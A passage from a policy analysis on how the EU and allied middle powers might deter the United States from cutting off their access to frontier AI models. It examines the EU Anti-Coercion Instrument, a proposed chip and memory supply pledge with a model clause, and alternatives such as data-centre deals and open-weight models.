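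They also had a WTO ruling in their favour. The United States has since blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped hearing cases in 2019, and no comparable body could rule on a cut in access to AI. Katada recommends building on the CPTPP, a trade pact that includes Japan, Canada and Britain but not the United States. However, the pact has no procedure for retaliating against outsiders. The EU has one, but Japan and South Korea have no vote in it.

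## Could the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument carry the pledge?

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI), in force since December 2023, lets it respond to economic pressure on any member state with tariffs, investment limits, export restrictions and other measures. No other likely member of a supply pledge has a law that comes as close to such a pledge. The ACI also covers the Netherlands and Germany, and ASML can't deliver EUV machines without both countries' consent.

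### How the instrument works

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), the legal text of the ACI, defines economic coercion as a foreign state applying or threatening a measure that affects trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state take, change, drop or avoid a particular decision. The test is the measure's purpose, not how much harm it does. A tariff on European steel would count as coercion if the foreign state offered to lift it in exchange for Danish territory, but not if the aim was to protect its own steelworks.

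The European Commission, the EU's executive, examines the foreign measure. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where the 27 governments vote, to confirm the finding by a qualified majority. A qualified majority is at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission then asks the foreign state to stop and offers talks. If the talks fail, it chooses a response from a list of ten types, and a committee of national officials votes on it, again by qualified majority. Under the ACI, the Commission may not go ahead if this committee is split, although it may for many other EU decisions.

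Supporters of a response have to win two votes, and in both, an abstention hurts their chances as much as a no vote. Four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population can block either vote. Germany and Italy together have almost a third, so they would need only two more countries the size of Czechia. Still, no single government can veto a response, unlike the EU's sanctions on Russia, which any government can veto.

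The regulation sets a normal time limit for most steps. The table applies these limits to the American order of 12 June 2026.

| Step | Normal limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission examines the measure | 4 months | 12 October 2026 |
| The Council decides whether it is coercion | 10 weeks | 21 December 2026 |
| The Commission holds talks and assesses whether to respond | 6 months | 21 June 2027 |
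| The response takes effect | 3 months | 21 September 2027 |

That is 466 days. The June access cut lasted eighteen days, so at this pace the Commission would still have been in the first month of its examination when Lutnick withdrew the order.

These limits are maximums, though, and the Commission could move much faster. It could examine a published order in a few days, and governments could vote within a week. It would still have to give Washington an adequate opportunity for talks and ask European companies how a response would affect them. National officials also normally get fourteen days' notice before a committee vote. Finishing in five or six weeks seems possible in an emergency, which is not much longer than the thirty days in the example pledge. But at least 15 governments would have to be willing to move that quickly towards a trade war with the United States.

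One little-noticed clause would suit a pledge rather well. If a foreign state has only threatened a measure, the EU can complete every step in advance and adopt a response that takes effect on the day the state carries out its threat. Ministers would then have nothing left to decide, and a government that wanted to back out would need help from others to stop the response. But the EU can't use this clause until a state makes a threat, and none preceded the June order.

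Under the ACI, the Commission would have to suspend a supply cutoff when the foreign state suspended its coercion. Until then, the cutoff would continue without a renewal vote.

### Was the June order coercion?

The order came from a government and clearly affected trade, because Anthropic was selling a service to European customers. Its purpose is the difficulty, because Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence but contained no demand of the EU or any member state. When he lifted the order, the concessions came from Anthropic. The Commission and the Council must also consider whether the foreign state has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and the regulation lists international peace and security as an example. Washington would certainly have argued that keeping a hacking tool from hostile intelligence services was such a concern.

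The June order most likely falls outside the regulation's definition of coercion. A case for including it would have to rest on context. The Commission can consider whether a country has a pattern of interference, and by June the Trump administration had several times used or threatened tariffs to seek changes in European policy. The order also came less than two months before the Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers, and a Commission spokesman had talked of using those powers to get access to Mythos. A lawyer could suggest that Washington meant to discourage this. But there is no sign that any American official linked the order to the enforcement powers, and the regulation requires a finding based on facts.

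The MATCH Act fits much better, because it threatens ASML with American controls to make the Dutch government adopt similar ones. The same would be true if the United States cut Dutch users off from frontier AI until their government complied. The United States could again cite security, but it could hardly deny having made a demand.

Governments could try to avoid the ACI by leaving the demand unspoken, but the target, such as the Dutch government, would still have to learn of the demand before it could give in. The more serious gap is that the ACI would not apply to a cutoff with no demand behind it. The United States might keep its best models at home to give its companies or army an advantage, without wanting anything from Europe in return. A pledge would be most useful in that case.

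The coercion label also matters legally. WTO rules generally forbid export bans. The EU may break these rules in response to coercion that violates international law, but no general rule obliges a country to sell its AI models to foreigners. Without a finding of coercion, the EU would have to defend an export ban on grounds of its own security. The United States has used that defence for its steel tariffs, so it would be poorly placed to object, but European governments have usually criticised the defence.

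### Who controls the machines

The Dutch government issues export licences for ASML's chipmaking machines, but trade policy belongs to the EU, and according to the regulation's preamble, members acting alone can't use trade measures to counter coercion. The Dutch could therefore sign a supply pledge that they lacked the power to carry out. They could refuse licences on security or foreign policy grounds, though ASML might challenge this in court as a pretext. Shipments to the United States may not even need an individual licence that the Dutch could refuse, because a general EU authorisation already covers most controlled goods sent there.

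The ACI could fill this gap. It allows restrictions on exports, even of goods already subject to export control. The Netherlands has only about 4% of the EU's population, so other member states could in theory restrict ASML's exports against its wishes. This would make the coalition harder to split, because Washington would have to win over a blocking minority to protect ASML's shipments, and a private deal with The Hague would not be enough. In practice, other governments would be very reluctant to outvote the Dutch about their largest technology company. Dutch officials would also still have to enforce the ban, and the machines that reached China in late 2023 suggest that enforcement might be weak.

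Other rules would weaken the response. If it works through licences, the Commission must first consider applying it only to new applications, and then to pending ones. The Commission may apply it to existing licences only in exceptional circumstances. ASML could therefore keep shipping for some time under licences it already held, and a customer that saw a dispute coming would order early.

Taiwan is a bigger obstacle, because an effective cutoff would have to cover TSMC's factories there. The regulation excuses the EU only from obligations it owes to the coercing state. Taiwan would not be that state, and it is a WTO member in its own right, so the EU would still have WTO obligations to it. The ACI is therefore a poor legal basis for refusing machines to TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors. It is a reasonable basis for refusing them to Intel in Arizona, but that would achieve little.

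The response must also be proportionate and may not exceed the injury to the EU. This matters for deterrence, which requires the chance of a response times its harm, q × H, to exceed the target's gain, G. If I is the injury to the EU, the proportionality rule means that H can't be larger than I, so the ACI can deter only when

q × I > G.

Suppose again that the access cut is worth 10 units to Washington, and that Washington puts the chance of a European response at 40%. The EU would have to suffer an injury of more than 25 units before it could threaten enough harm to deter the cut. The actual rule is less exact, because the Commission also weighs how serious the coercion is, and there is no settled method for valuing lost access to an AI model. Even so, the permitted response would have been small in June, when one of several comparable models disappeared for less than three weeks. If a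 country cut off every provider for a year, the injury would be far greater and the EU could respond much more forcefully.

Most of the list concerns what enters Europe rather than what leaves it. The EU could shut American companies out of public contracts, limit their banking and investment, or suspend protection for their patents and copyrights, though that suspension wouldn't give Europeans a copy of a frontier model. These measures threaten the earnings of many American companies at once, and Europe doesn't need Taiwan's cooperation to apply them. So the EU's strongest response under the ACI is probably one of these measures rather than a supply cutoff.

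### Partners outside the EU

Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada can't trigger the ACI or vote on a response. South Korea's absence matters most because it produces HBM. But the regulation requires the Commission to consult or cooperate with other countries facing similar coercion, and with any other interested country. The Commission and these countries may share information and coordinate their responses, and the Commission must take those countries' measures into account when it designs its own.

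None of this obliges anyone to act. If Seoul stopped HBM exports thirty days after an access cut while the EU took all the time it is allowed, South Korea would face American retaliation alone for more than a year. Seoul would be sensible to wait until the Council had at least confirmed the coercion, and the EU would have similar reasons to wait for Seoul.

The EU has some regular contacts to build on. On 30 November, EU trade ministers discussed relations with the CPTPP countries, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026). The meeting wasn't about resisting Washington, and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined by video that afternoon to discuss transatlantic cooperation.

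Even inside the EU, acting on behalf of another country is legally awkward. Jackson and Paddeu (2025), in *‘To deter and counteract economic coercion’*, consider what happens when a foreign state coerces only one member. That member may respond by breaking obligations it owes to the coercer, but the other members would also have to apply the EU's measures, even though they have suffered no legal injury. The regulation's preamble describes coercion of one member as affecting the whole internal market, but Jackson and Paddeu argue that an economic effect is not a legal injury. They test four possible justifications for the other members' participation and find none entirely convincing.

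This argument would have mattered little in June, when users in every member state lost access, but it would matter if Washington cut off only the Dutch. It would apply with at least as much force to Japan and South Korea. The United States is unlikely to litigate the point, given how it has weakened the WTO's court, but a government that didn't want to help the Dutch could cite the argument.

### From Lithuania to Greenland

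The Commission had been planning an anti-coercion law for most of 2021 when China began blocking Lithuanian goods over the Taiwanese office in Vilnius. It published its proposal on 8 December 2021, and the dispute became the standard example of why the EU needed such a law. Jackson and Paddeu note that members of the European Parliament also cited the Turkish president's call for a boycott of French goods. The law entered into force on 27 December 2023, according to a briefing by EPRS, the European Parliament's research service. That was more than two years after the proposal and too late to help Lithuania.

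President Trump's tariffs gave the EU its first good opportunity to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument. In April 2025 member governments approved tariffs on about €21 billion of American goods in response to his steel and aluminium tariffs. The EU suspended its tariffs the next day, when he paused most of his others. In July member governments approved tariffs on a longer list of goods worth €93 billion, including aircraft and bourbon, to start on 7 August. After the trade deal of 27 July, the EU suspended those tariffs for six months.

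Both lists were based on an older law about enforcing trade rights, not on the ACI, though some governments reportedly considered the ACI that July. In May the Commission had also asked companies about restricting €4.4 billion of steel scrap and chemical exports to the United States. It left out chipmaking machines, which would have been a far stronger threat.

The Greenland dispute came much closer to the definition of coercion. On 17 January 2026 Trump announced a 10% tariff on goods from eight European countries, six of them EU members, to begin on 1 February and rise to 25% in June. The tariff would last until they agreed to an American purchase of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. President Macron called for using the ACI, but most of the 27 EU governments remained sceptical, as The Korea Times (2026) reported. Trump dropped the tariffs on 21 January.

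Supporters of a firm European line can point out that the suspended €93 billion retaliation list was due to return on 7 February. That threat was easy to believe because the list would return without a vote by governments. The threat to use the ACI was much weaker, because the Commission had not opened an examination and many governments opposed using the instrument.

The fall in American share prices is at least as good an explanation for Trump's retreat. The S&P 500 index fell by about 2% on 20 January, its worst day since October. Trump backed down the next day after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, and announcing a "framework" for a future deal on Greenland and the Arctic, which let him present the retreat as a success. Some Republicans in Congress had also objected to threatening an ally.

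The timing suggests that the markets and the meeting with Rutte better explain why Trump backed down. But investors were selling partly because they feared a trade war, and they would have feared it less if they had expected Europe to accept the tariffs quietly. Europe's threat to retaliate therefore probably contributed by frightening investors rather than by persuading Trump directly. Most of that effect came from the €93 billion list, and little from the ACI. After Trump dropped his tariff threat, the Commission moved to suspend the list for another six months.

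The EU doesn't appear to have used the ACI as of early December 2026, or even to have held a Council vote finding coercion. That doesn't prove the law useless, since an effective deterrent may never need to be used. But it did not prevent the clearest case so far, when Washington threatened EU members with tariffs over Greenland two years after the law entered into force.

### Plans for reform

The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, published in November 2026, blames the Council vote. Its author, Lukas Schaupp, uses a dataset of 27 episodes since 2016 in which other countries put economic pressure on EU members. Even the broadest directly affected only seven members, and 12 of the 27 never appear in the data. In every case, then, at least eight governments with little at stake would have had to vote for a finding of coercion, knowing that it might lead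 to a trade war. (Many of the episodes happened before the ACI existed, so they show how pressure is distributed, not how often the Council refused to act.)

Schaupp would let the Commission make the finding of coercion alone. It would have to open an examination when published indicators were met, so it couldn't avoid one for political reasons. Governments would keep control over the response, the members hit hardest would get more generous support, and urgent cases would move faster.

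These changes would help most if Washington cut off one or two countries. The Dutch could get an official finding of coercion without first persuading 14 other governments, and that finding might encourage South Korea to act. But governments would still vote on the response, and any that feared American retaliation would object then. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) concede in *Europe needs new trade tools* that the real constraint is political, not technical. Indicators could also miss an access cut. Fable had been on sale for three days when Europeans lost it, so trade figures would have shown almost nothing.

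The Commission is also preparing a new trade tool. In October France and Germany asked for a rapid response to countries that use trade as a weapon, according to the Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026). On 30 November the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said he would present a tool on 9 December for restricting access to the EU market where the EU's interests require it. B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026) reports that the tool is expected to let the Commission act before finishing an investigation. Šefčovič called it country-neutral, though the main concern is cheap Chinese imports.

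The tool, provisionally called "ReadyEU", would block certain goods and services from entering the EU, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Ma (2026) in *EU reportedly nears new trade tool to restrict market access*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. By that description, it could threaten American sales in Europe but couldn't stop exports of EUV machines. Zurstrassen and Schaupp warn that new instruments may not be ready until well into 2027, and at the pace of the ACI it would be the end of 2028.

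A companion tool, meant to reduce dependence on single suppliers, may have a more useful voting rule. The Commission could impose extra tariffs unless a qualified majority of governments objected, according to 观察者网's *欧盟对华憋新招* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Euractiv. Seven affected countries need at least eight others to join them under the ACI, whereas under this rule their opponents would need 15 of the remaining 20 governments to block the tariffs. A similar rule for export restrictions would make a European threat much more credible, but governments would first have to agree to give up that much control over their companies' exports.

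## What would make the pledge more credible, and what are the alternatives?

Governments inside and outside the EU dislike giving up control over their exports. A well-drafted pledge would ask them to give up as little as possible and settle in advance the questions that ministers could later use as excuses not to act. But each improvement has a drawback, and some of the alternatives demand much less of governments than any pledge.

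### Design choices

A narrow trigger makes it harder for a reluctant member to argue that the pledge doesn't apply. If the pledge covers only written government orders, an independent panel could settle the facts within days by publishing whether an order exists and whose access it removes. The panel should not judge whether the order was justified, since that would take months and no government would accept the answer. The drawback is that Washington can do a lot to limit access without a written order, as OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 showed.

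A pledge by four countries would be more credible than one by ten, most of which would have nothing to withhold. South Korea has HBM, the Netherlands and Germany together control EUV machines, and Japan has photoresist and the tools that apply it. If each country independently has an 80% chance of acting, all four would act 41% of the time, and all ten only 11%. A small group is also less likely to weaken its list of goods, as the League of Nations did in 1935. Britain, Canada, Norway and others could join as paying partners. But Washington would have only four governments to punish or win over, and in practice perhaps only South Korea's.

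A compensation fund that all the partners pay into would address free-riding. Samsung and SK hynix sell HBM at a rate of about $65 billion a year. If all of those sales stopped for six months and the two firms made up two-thirds of the revenue by selling ordinary memory, they would lose about $11 billion, or a little over $2 billion for each of five partners. The partners should deposit the money before any crisis, so that none of them can pay late. A fund of this size would cover only lost sales. Compensating South Korean carmakers for a new American tariff would cost billions more, and no fund could replace American troops if the United States withdrew them.

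Parliaments could also set conditions on export licences by law in advance. A licence to export HBM would lapse as soon as the panel reported an order, and Samsung's contracts would contain the same condition so that customers couldn't sue. Officials could then no longer keep trade going by quietly honouring old contracts. However, buyers would see the risk every time they signed a contract, and Nvidia would pay extra for unconditional supply from Micron over conditional supply from SK hynix. In Europe, the EU would have to pass the law because it controls trade policy.

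The members could escalate in steps, because a complete stop on the first day would be far out of proportion to an order that might last three weeks. They could start by delaying the servicing of chipmaking machines in American factories, which would cost ASML little and would prompt Intel and Micron to complain to Washington before they had lost much output. They would stop supplying HBM and new machines later. But gradual pressure gives the target time to adapt, as Japan's licensing scheme did for South Korea after 2019, so each step needs a fixed date and the whole sequence should take only weeks.

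Because the measures reverse automatically, Washington can be sure that backing down will end them. But it could restore access for a few weeks while American companies restocked, then cut it again. To prevent this, the pledge could state that if Washington orders another cutoff within a year, the measures resume at the point where they stopped.

### A model clause

A clause that combined these choices might read:

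1. This clause applies when a provider state orders a provider to deny users in a member country a frontier model that the order leaves it free to supply at home.
2. Within seven days, a panel that the members appointed in advance publishes whether such an order exists and whom it covers.
3. Fourteen days after the order, members delay all servicing of chipmaking machines in the provider state. Thirty days after it, they stop exporting chipmaking machines to the provider state and HBM to its AI companies, wherever those companies take delivery.
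4. The compensation fund pays the affected companies monthly from the day their exports stop.
5. All measures end within two days of the order's withdrawal for every member country. If a similar order follows within a year, the count of days resumes where it stopped.

The table applies this clause to the order of June 2026.

| Date | Day | What happened | What the clause would have required |
|---|---|---|---|
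| 12 June | 0 | Anthropic received the order and shut down both models worldwide | The count begins |
| 13–14 June | 1–2 | Britain lobbied for an exemption | Nothing yet, and an exemption for Britain alone would not stop the count |
| 19 June | 7 | Both models were still unavailable | The panel publishes its finding |
| 26 June | 14 | Lutnick exempted about 100 American organisations for Mythos | Members begin to delay servicing |
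| 30 June | 18 | Lutnick withdrew the order | Servicing resumes by 2 July |
| 12 July | 30 | Fable had been back for eleven days | The full stop, if the order had still been in force |

The panel's decision would have been easy, because the trigger depends on the order's wording, not on whether Americans kept their access.

Six days of delayed servicing would hardly have affected a factory's output. The political effect is harder to guess. Anthropic and the administration were already settling their dispute by 26 June, and President Trump might have kept the order in place longer to avoid appearing to give in to the Dutch.

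The clause also would not have covered OpenAI's restricted release or Europe's longer wait for Mythos, both of which bothered allies that summer. Winter-Levy and his colleagues note that less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced Mythos access for governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

### Security reasons and quiet discrimination

Washington might have a sound reason to withdraw a model. The clause doesn't apply if the model is withdrawn from everyone, so the difficult orders are those that exclude only foreigners. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a model can't be very dangerous if any American firm can buy it without a serious background check. That is a good argument against a general security exception, but it overlooks which legal tools American officials have. Shamir finds it plausible that officials wanted to stop Fable for everyone in June, and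 they may have had no quicker tool than an export control, which applies only to foreigners.

The members could therefore allow one thirty-day pause for each model, if the government citing security shows the panel its evidence in confidence. In the June case, the first delays would then have begun on 26 July, nearly four weeks after the order ended. But Washington would claim the pause every time, and American companies would use the thirty days to build up stocks.

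Restricted models such as Mythos need separate treatment, because Washington would attach security standards to any wider access. Woodward and Rogoyski want provider states to publish their criteria for restrictions and to keep access open for allied cyberdefence agencies and critical infrastructure operators, even when they close it to others. Until governments agree on such rules, it would be better to leave restricted models out of a pledge, although Europe's cyberdefenders missed those models most in June.

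Quiet discrimination is harder to deal with than a complete cutoff. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* separates three dangers for countries that import AI: a provider may raise prices or sell them a weaker version, throttle their supply when computing power is scarce, or cut them off completely. The model clause covers only a complete cutoff. Throttling is especially difficult to prove because a provider can always blame a chip shortage. Customers also can't stockpile AI to protect themselves.

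The panel could look for discrimination by buying ordinary accounts in Seoul, Rotterdam and Chicago and sending the same requests from each every week. Differences in speed, refusals or accuracy would soon show up, and release dates are public. But the tests wouldn't show who was responsible. In 2023, for example, Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU five months later than in the United States because of European regulation, and no American official had asked it to wait. If the coalition withheld memory chips over a delay like that, it would be punishing the US government for a company's legal caution.

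A milder response would suit such cases better. The panel would publish the difference and ask the provider to explain it. If there were evidence that the government had requested a delay, the members could delay servicing in American factories by the same number of days. This would rarely deter anyone, since officials can make such requests by telephone and leave little evidence. For price rises and weaker versions, Leicht suggests buying from several competing providers, which works well unless the government pressures all of them.

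### The alternatives

Middle powers have other ways to protect their access, or to manage without it.

| Option | Main cost | Time before it helps | Exposure to American pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply pledge | About $11 billion for six months of lost HBM sales, plus retaliation | As soon as it is in force, after long negotiations | High |
| Data centres in exchange for access | Land, electricity and faster permits; companies pay for most construction | One to two years | Medium, because an export order overrides a contract |
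| Joint frontier model | $500 billion or more | About four years | Very high until the model exists |
| Layered strategy | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars per country | Months for stored models, longer for data centres | Fairly low |
| Open-weight models alone | Chips and electricity to run them | Weeks, if the chips are available | Low once downloaded |
| Turning to China | Much of the relationship with the United States | Unclear | Highest |
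| European capacity | Hundreds of billions of euros | Many years | Medium, because Europe imports its AI chips |

Leicht prefers to trade data centres for access. He thinks a country that could deliver a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would have an attractive offer, since a large data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months. A financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) supports him on the value of speed. In the model, how soon a data centre starts running matters more than energy prices or taxes, and a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a country that delivered a gigawatt a year sooner would save the company over $5 billion.

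That is probably enough to get a written promise of parity from a provider. But the promise wouldn't bind the US government, and Leicht knew of no country that had obtained one by June. The United Arab Emirates had struggled just to get permission to import the chips. In Norway, OpenAI partly withdrew from its planned data centre, which became largely a Microsoft project.

Leicht's joint frontier model would remove the dependence, if it worked. Governments would pay upfront, with no way to get their money back, and let a private-style laboratory decide how to spend it. Leicht told Reed in an interview that he expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would put it close to $600 billion by December 2026.

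The project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and, at first, American coding agents for its engineers. Washington could block both. Leicht's answer is to threaten the supply of chipmaking machines and memory, so the project would depend on much the same coalition as a pledge. He also expects Japan and South Korea, the two countries that have HBM and photoresist, to stay out at first because they value their own relationships with Washington. Leicht complains in *The Moonshot* that nobody with frontier ambitions has worked out how to protect such a project from both American coercion and angry voters. Ward-Jackson warns that AI may split into specialised models, which would make a huge bet on one general model a costly mistake.

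Woodward and Rogoyski make a much more modest proposal, that organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different provider states, and keep an open-weight model in reserve. Governments should store copies of such models domestically, build data centres that can run them, and regularly practise switching over. They estimate that domestic capacity for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open model to a national language would cost a few million. An access cut like June's would then reduce a country's AI capability but not eliminate it.

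For most countries this is the best value on the list, and it makes sense with or without a pledge. It doesn't make them equal to the frontier, though, and Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability a floor. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Open-weight models are the cheapest part of this strategy, but middle powers would depend on others to keep releasing them. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* explains that China spreads cheap, nearly frontier models partly because American export controls limit its other options. Beijing could stop once foreigners depend on the models. Washington might also interfere. In July 2026, reports that it was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models prompted a protest letter on behalf of 179 company founders and other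 members of a technology association. A downloaded copy would still work after either decision, but it would gradually fall behind newer models. Running it also takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends clusters of at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3.

Davidson's plan for Forethought relies mostly on cooperation with the United States. Middle powers would host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and support American foreign policy, and would turn to China if the United States refused them access. He is right that a threat to leave requires an alternative supplier. But threatening to turn to China would give the United States a strong security reason to withhold its models, and China can restrict its own models just as easily. The threat makes sense only for a government that has already lost American protection or expects to lose it.

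Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, rejects this whole approach. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) argues that Europe cannot secure fair treatment by offering American companies its factories, industrial data and sites for data centres. She says that profits go to whoever has more bargaining power, which depends on having alternatives, and that long-term contracts are almost never enforceable. Once a manufacturer has built its operations around one company's model, she argues, it has no alternative left. She thinks Europe made the same mistake when its businesses came to depend on American search engines and app stores that had promised fair access. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) also objects to the term "middle power", which she thinks casts Europe as a supplicant.

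Her argument is strong against Leicht's data centre deals but much weaker against a supply pledge. ASML's customers have no alternative, so by her own reasoning Europe has bargaining power there. She wants Europe to build its own AI infrastructure, and points out that open-weight models have weakened the case for accepting any terms to get American ones. Building that infrastructure would reduce the harm from an access cut, but slowly. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the EU's planned "gigafactories" would each hold about 100,000 AI processors, all imported, compared with some 550,000 at SpaceX's Colossus 2. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry.

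### When leverage is worth its price

The choice among these options depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his colleagues describe four scenarios, based on how fast AI progresses and how large a lead the best models have, which they call the frontier premium. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. A few American companies prevent others from copying their models, and national security agencies push to limit who can use them. The other three scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage".

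In Chokepoint World, members would gain most from restored access, so they would have most reason to carry out a pledge. But Washington would also gain most from keeping its models to itself, so it would be hardest to deter. Only an HBM cutoff would help much, because a cutoff of new EUV machines would take effect too late. The Carnegie researchers find chokepoints valuable in almost every scenario, and they are probably right that members should acquire them early. However, owning a chokepoint is less risky than threatening to use it, and does not require signing a pledge.

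A pledge would probably work best if the premium were large and AI progress were slow. Members would badly want access, and a cutoff would have a year or two to take effect before the contest was over. If the premium were small, money for chips and electricity would help more than a pledge, however fast AI improved, because a country that could run open-weight models on a large scale would lose little by being cut off.

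Late 2026 has features of more than one scenario. Progress is fast, but open-weight models are close enough to the best closed ones that most businesses face only a small premium. Cybersecurity agencies face a longer lag and are already closer to Chokepoint World. These conditions favour the layered strategy for the economy as a whole and negotiated access for the agencies, with a pledge in reserve in case the premium grows.

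### How a pledge could backfire

An administration that intended to restrict access anyway would have a reason to act while the members were still negotiating, because a cut could trigger a joint supply cutoff only after the pledge took effect. This seems unlikely if the cut is worth as little to Washington as June's apparently was. It is easier to imagine a smaller reprisal, such as leaving the signatories off the list for the next restricted model, which wouldn't require a public order.

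Members could reduce the risk by negotiating quietly and publishing the pledge only once it was in force. But the talks would be hard to keep secret, because parliaments pass licence conditions in public and the four governments would be asking several others for money. Leicht thinks Washington might let a joint frontier model get started because it wouldn't take the project seriously. A pledge couldn't benefit in the same way, because it deters only if Washington takes it seriously.

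The more serious danger is that the United States would replace its allied suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a case in which the United States was the supplier. It stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A published threat to withhold HBM would give Washington the same motive to develop its own supply.

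Suppose a supply cutoff would do the United States 50 units of harm today, Washington puts the chance of it at 40%, and cutting off AI access is worth 10 units to Washington. The pledge deters Washington as long as the potential harm stays above 25 units, since 40% of 25 is 10. If American companies reduce their dependence by 10% a year, the harm falls to that level in about six and a half years. If the pledge leads them to reduce it by 20% a year, this takes only about three years, so the pledge would work for about half as long.

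Some goods would take longer to replace than others. Rebuilding ASML's expertise could take as long as building Galileo, which didn't offer its first services until December 2016. HBM would be easier to replace, because Micron already makes it and has received American subsidies for new factories. Those subsidies began before anyone proposed a pledge, so the members would be speeding up a decline in their leverage that had already begun.

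The members might slow the development of substitutes by offering something in return. Leicht describes a bargain in which the coalition keeps expanding its supplies to the United States, does not sell the same goods to China, and gets to buy a share of the finished chips. A pledge could likewise guarantee supply as long as access stayed open. American chipmakers would then have less reason to pay for substitutes and more reason to lobby against an access cut. But the members would have to stop using the same goods as leverage in other disputes, so the Dutch could no longer hint at withholding ASML's machines over the MATCH Act.
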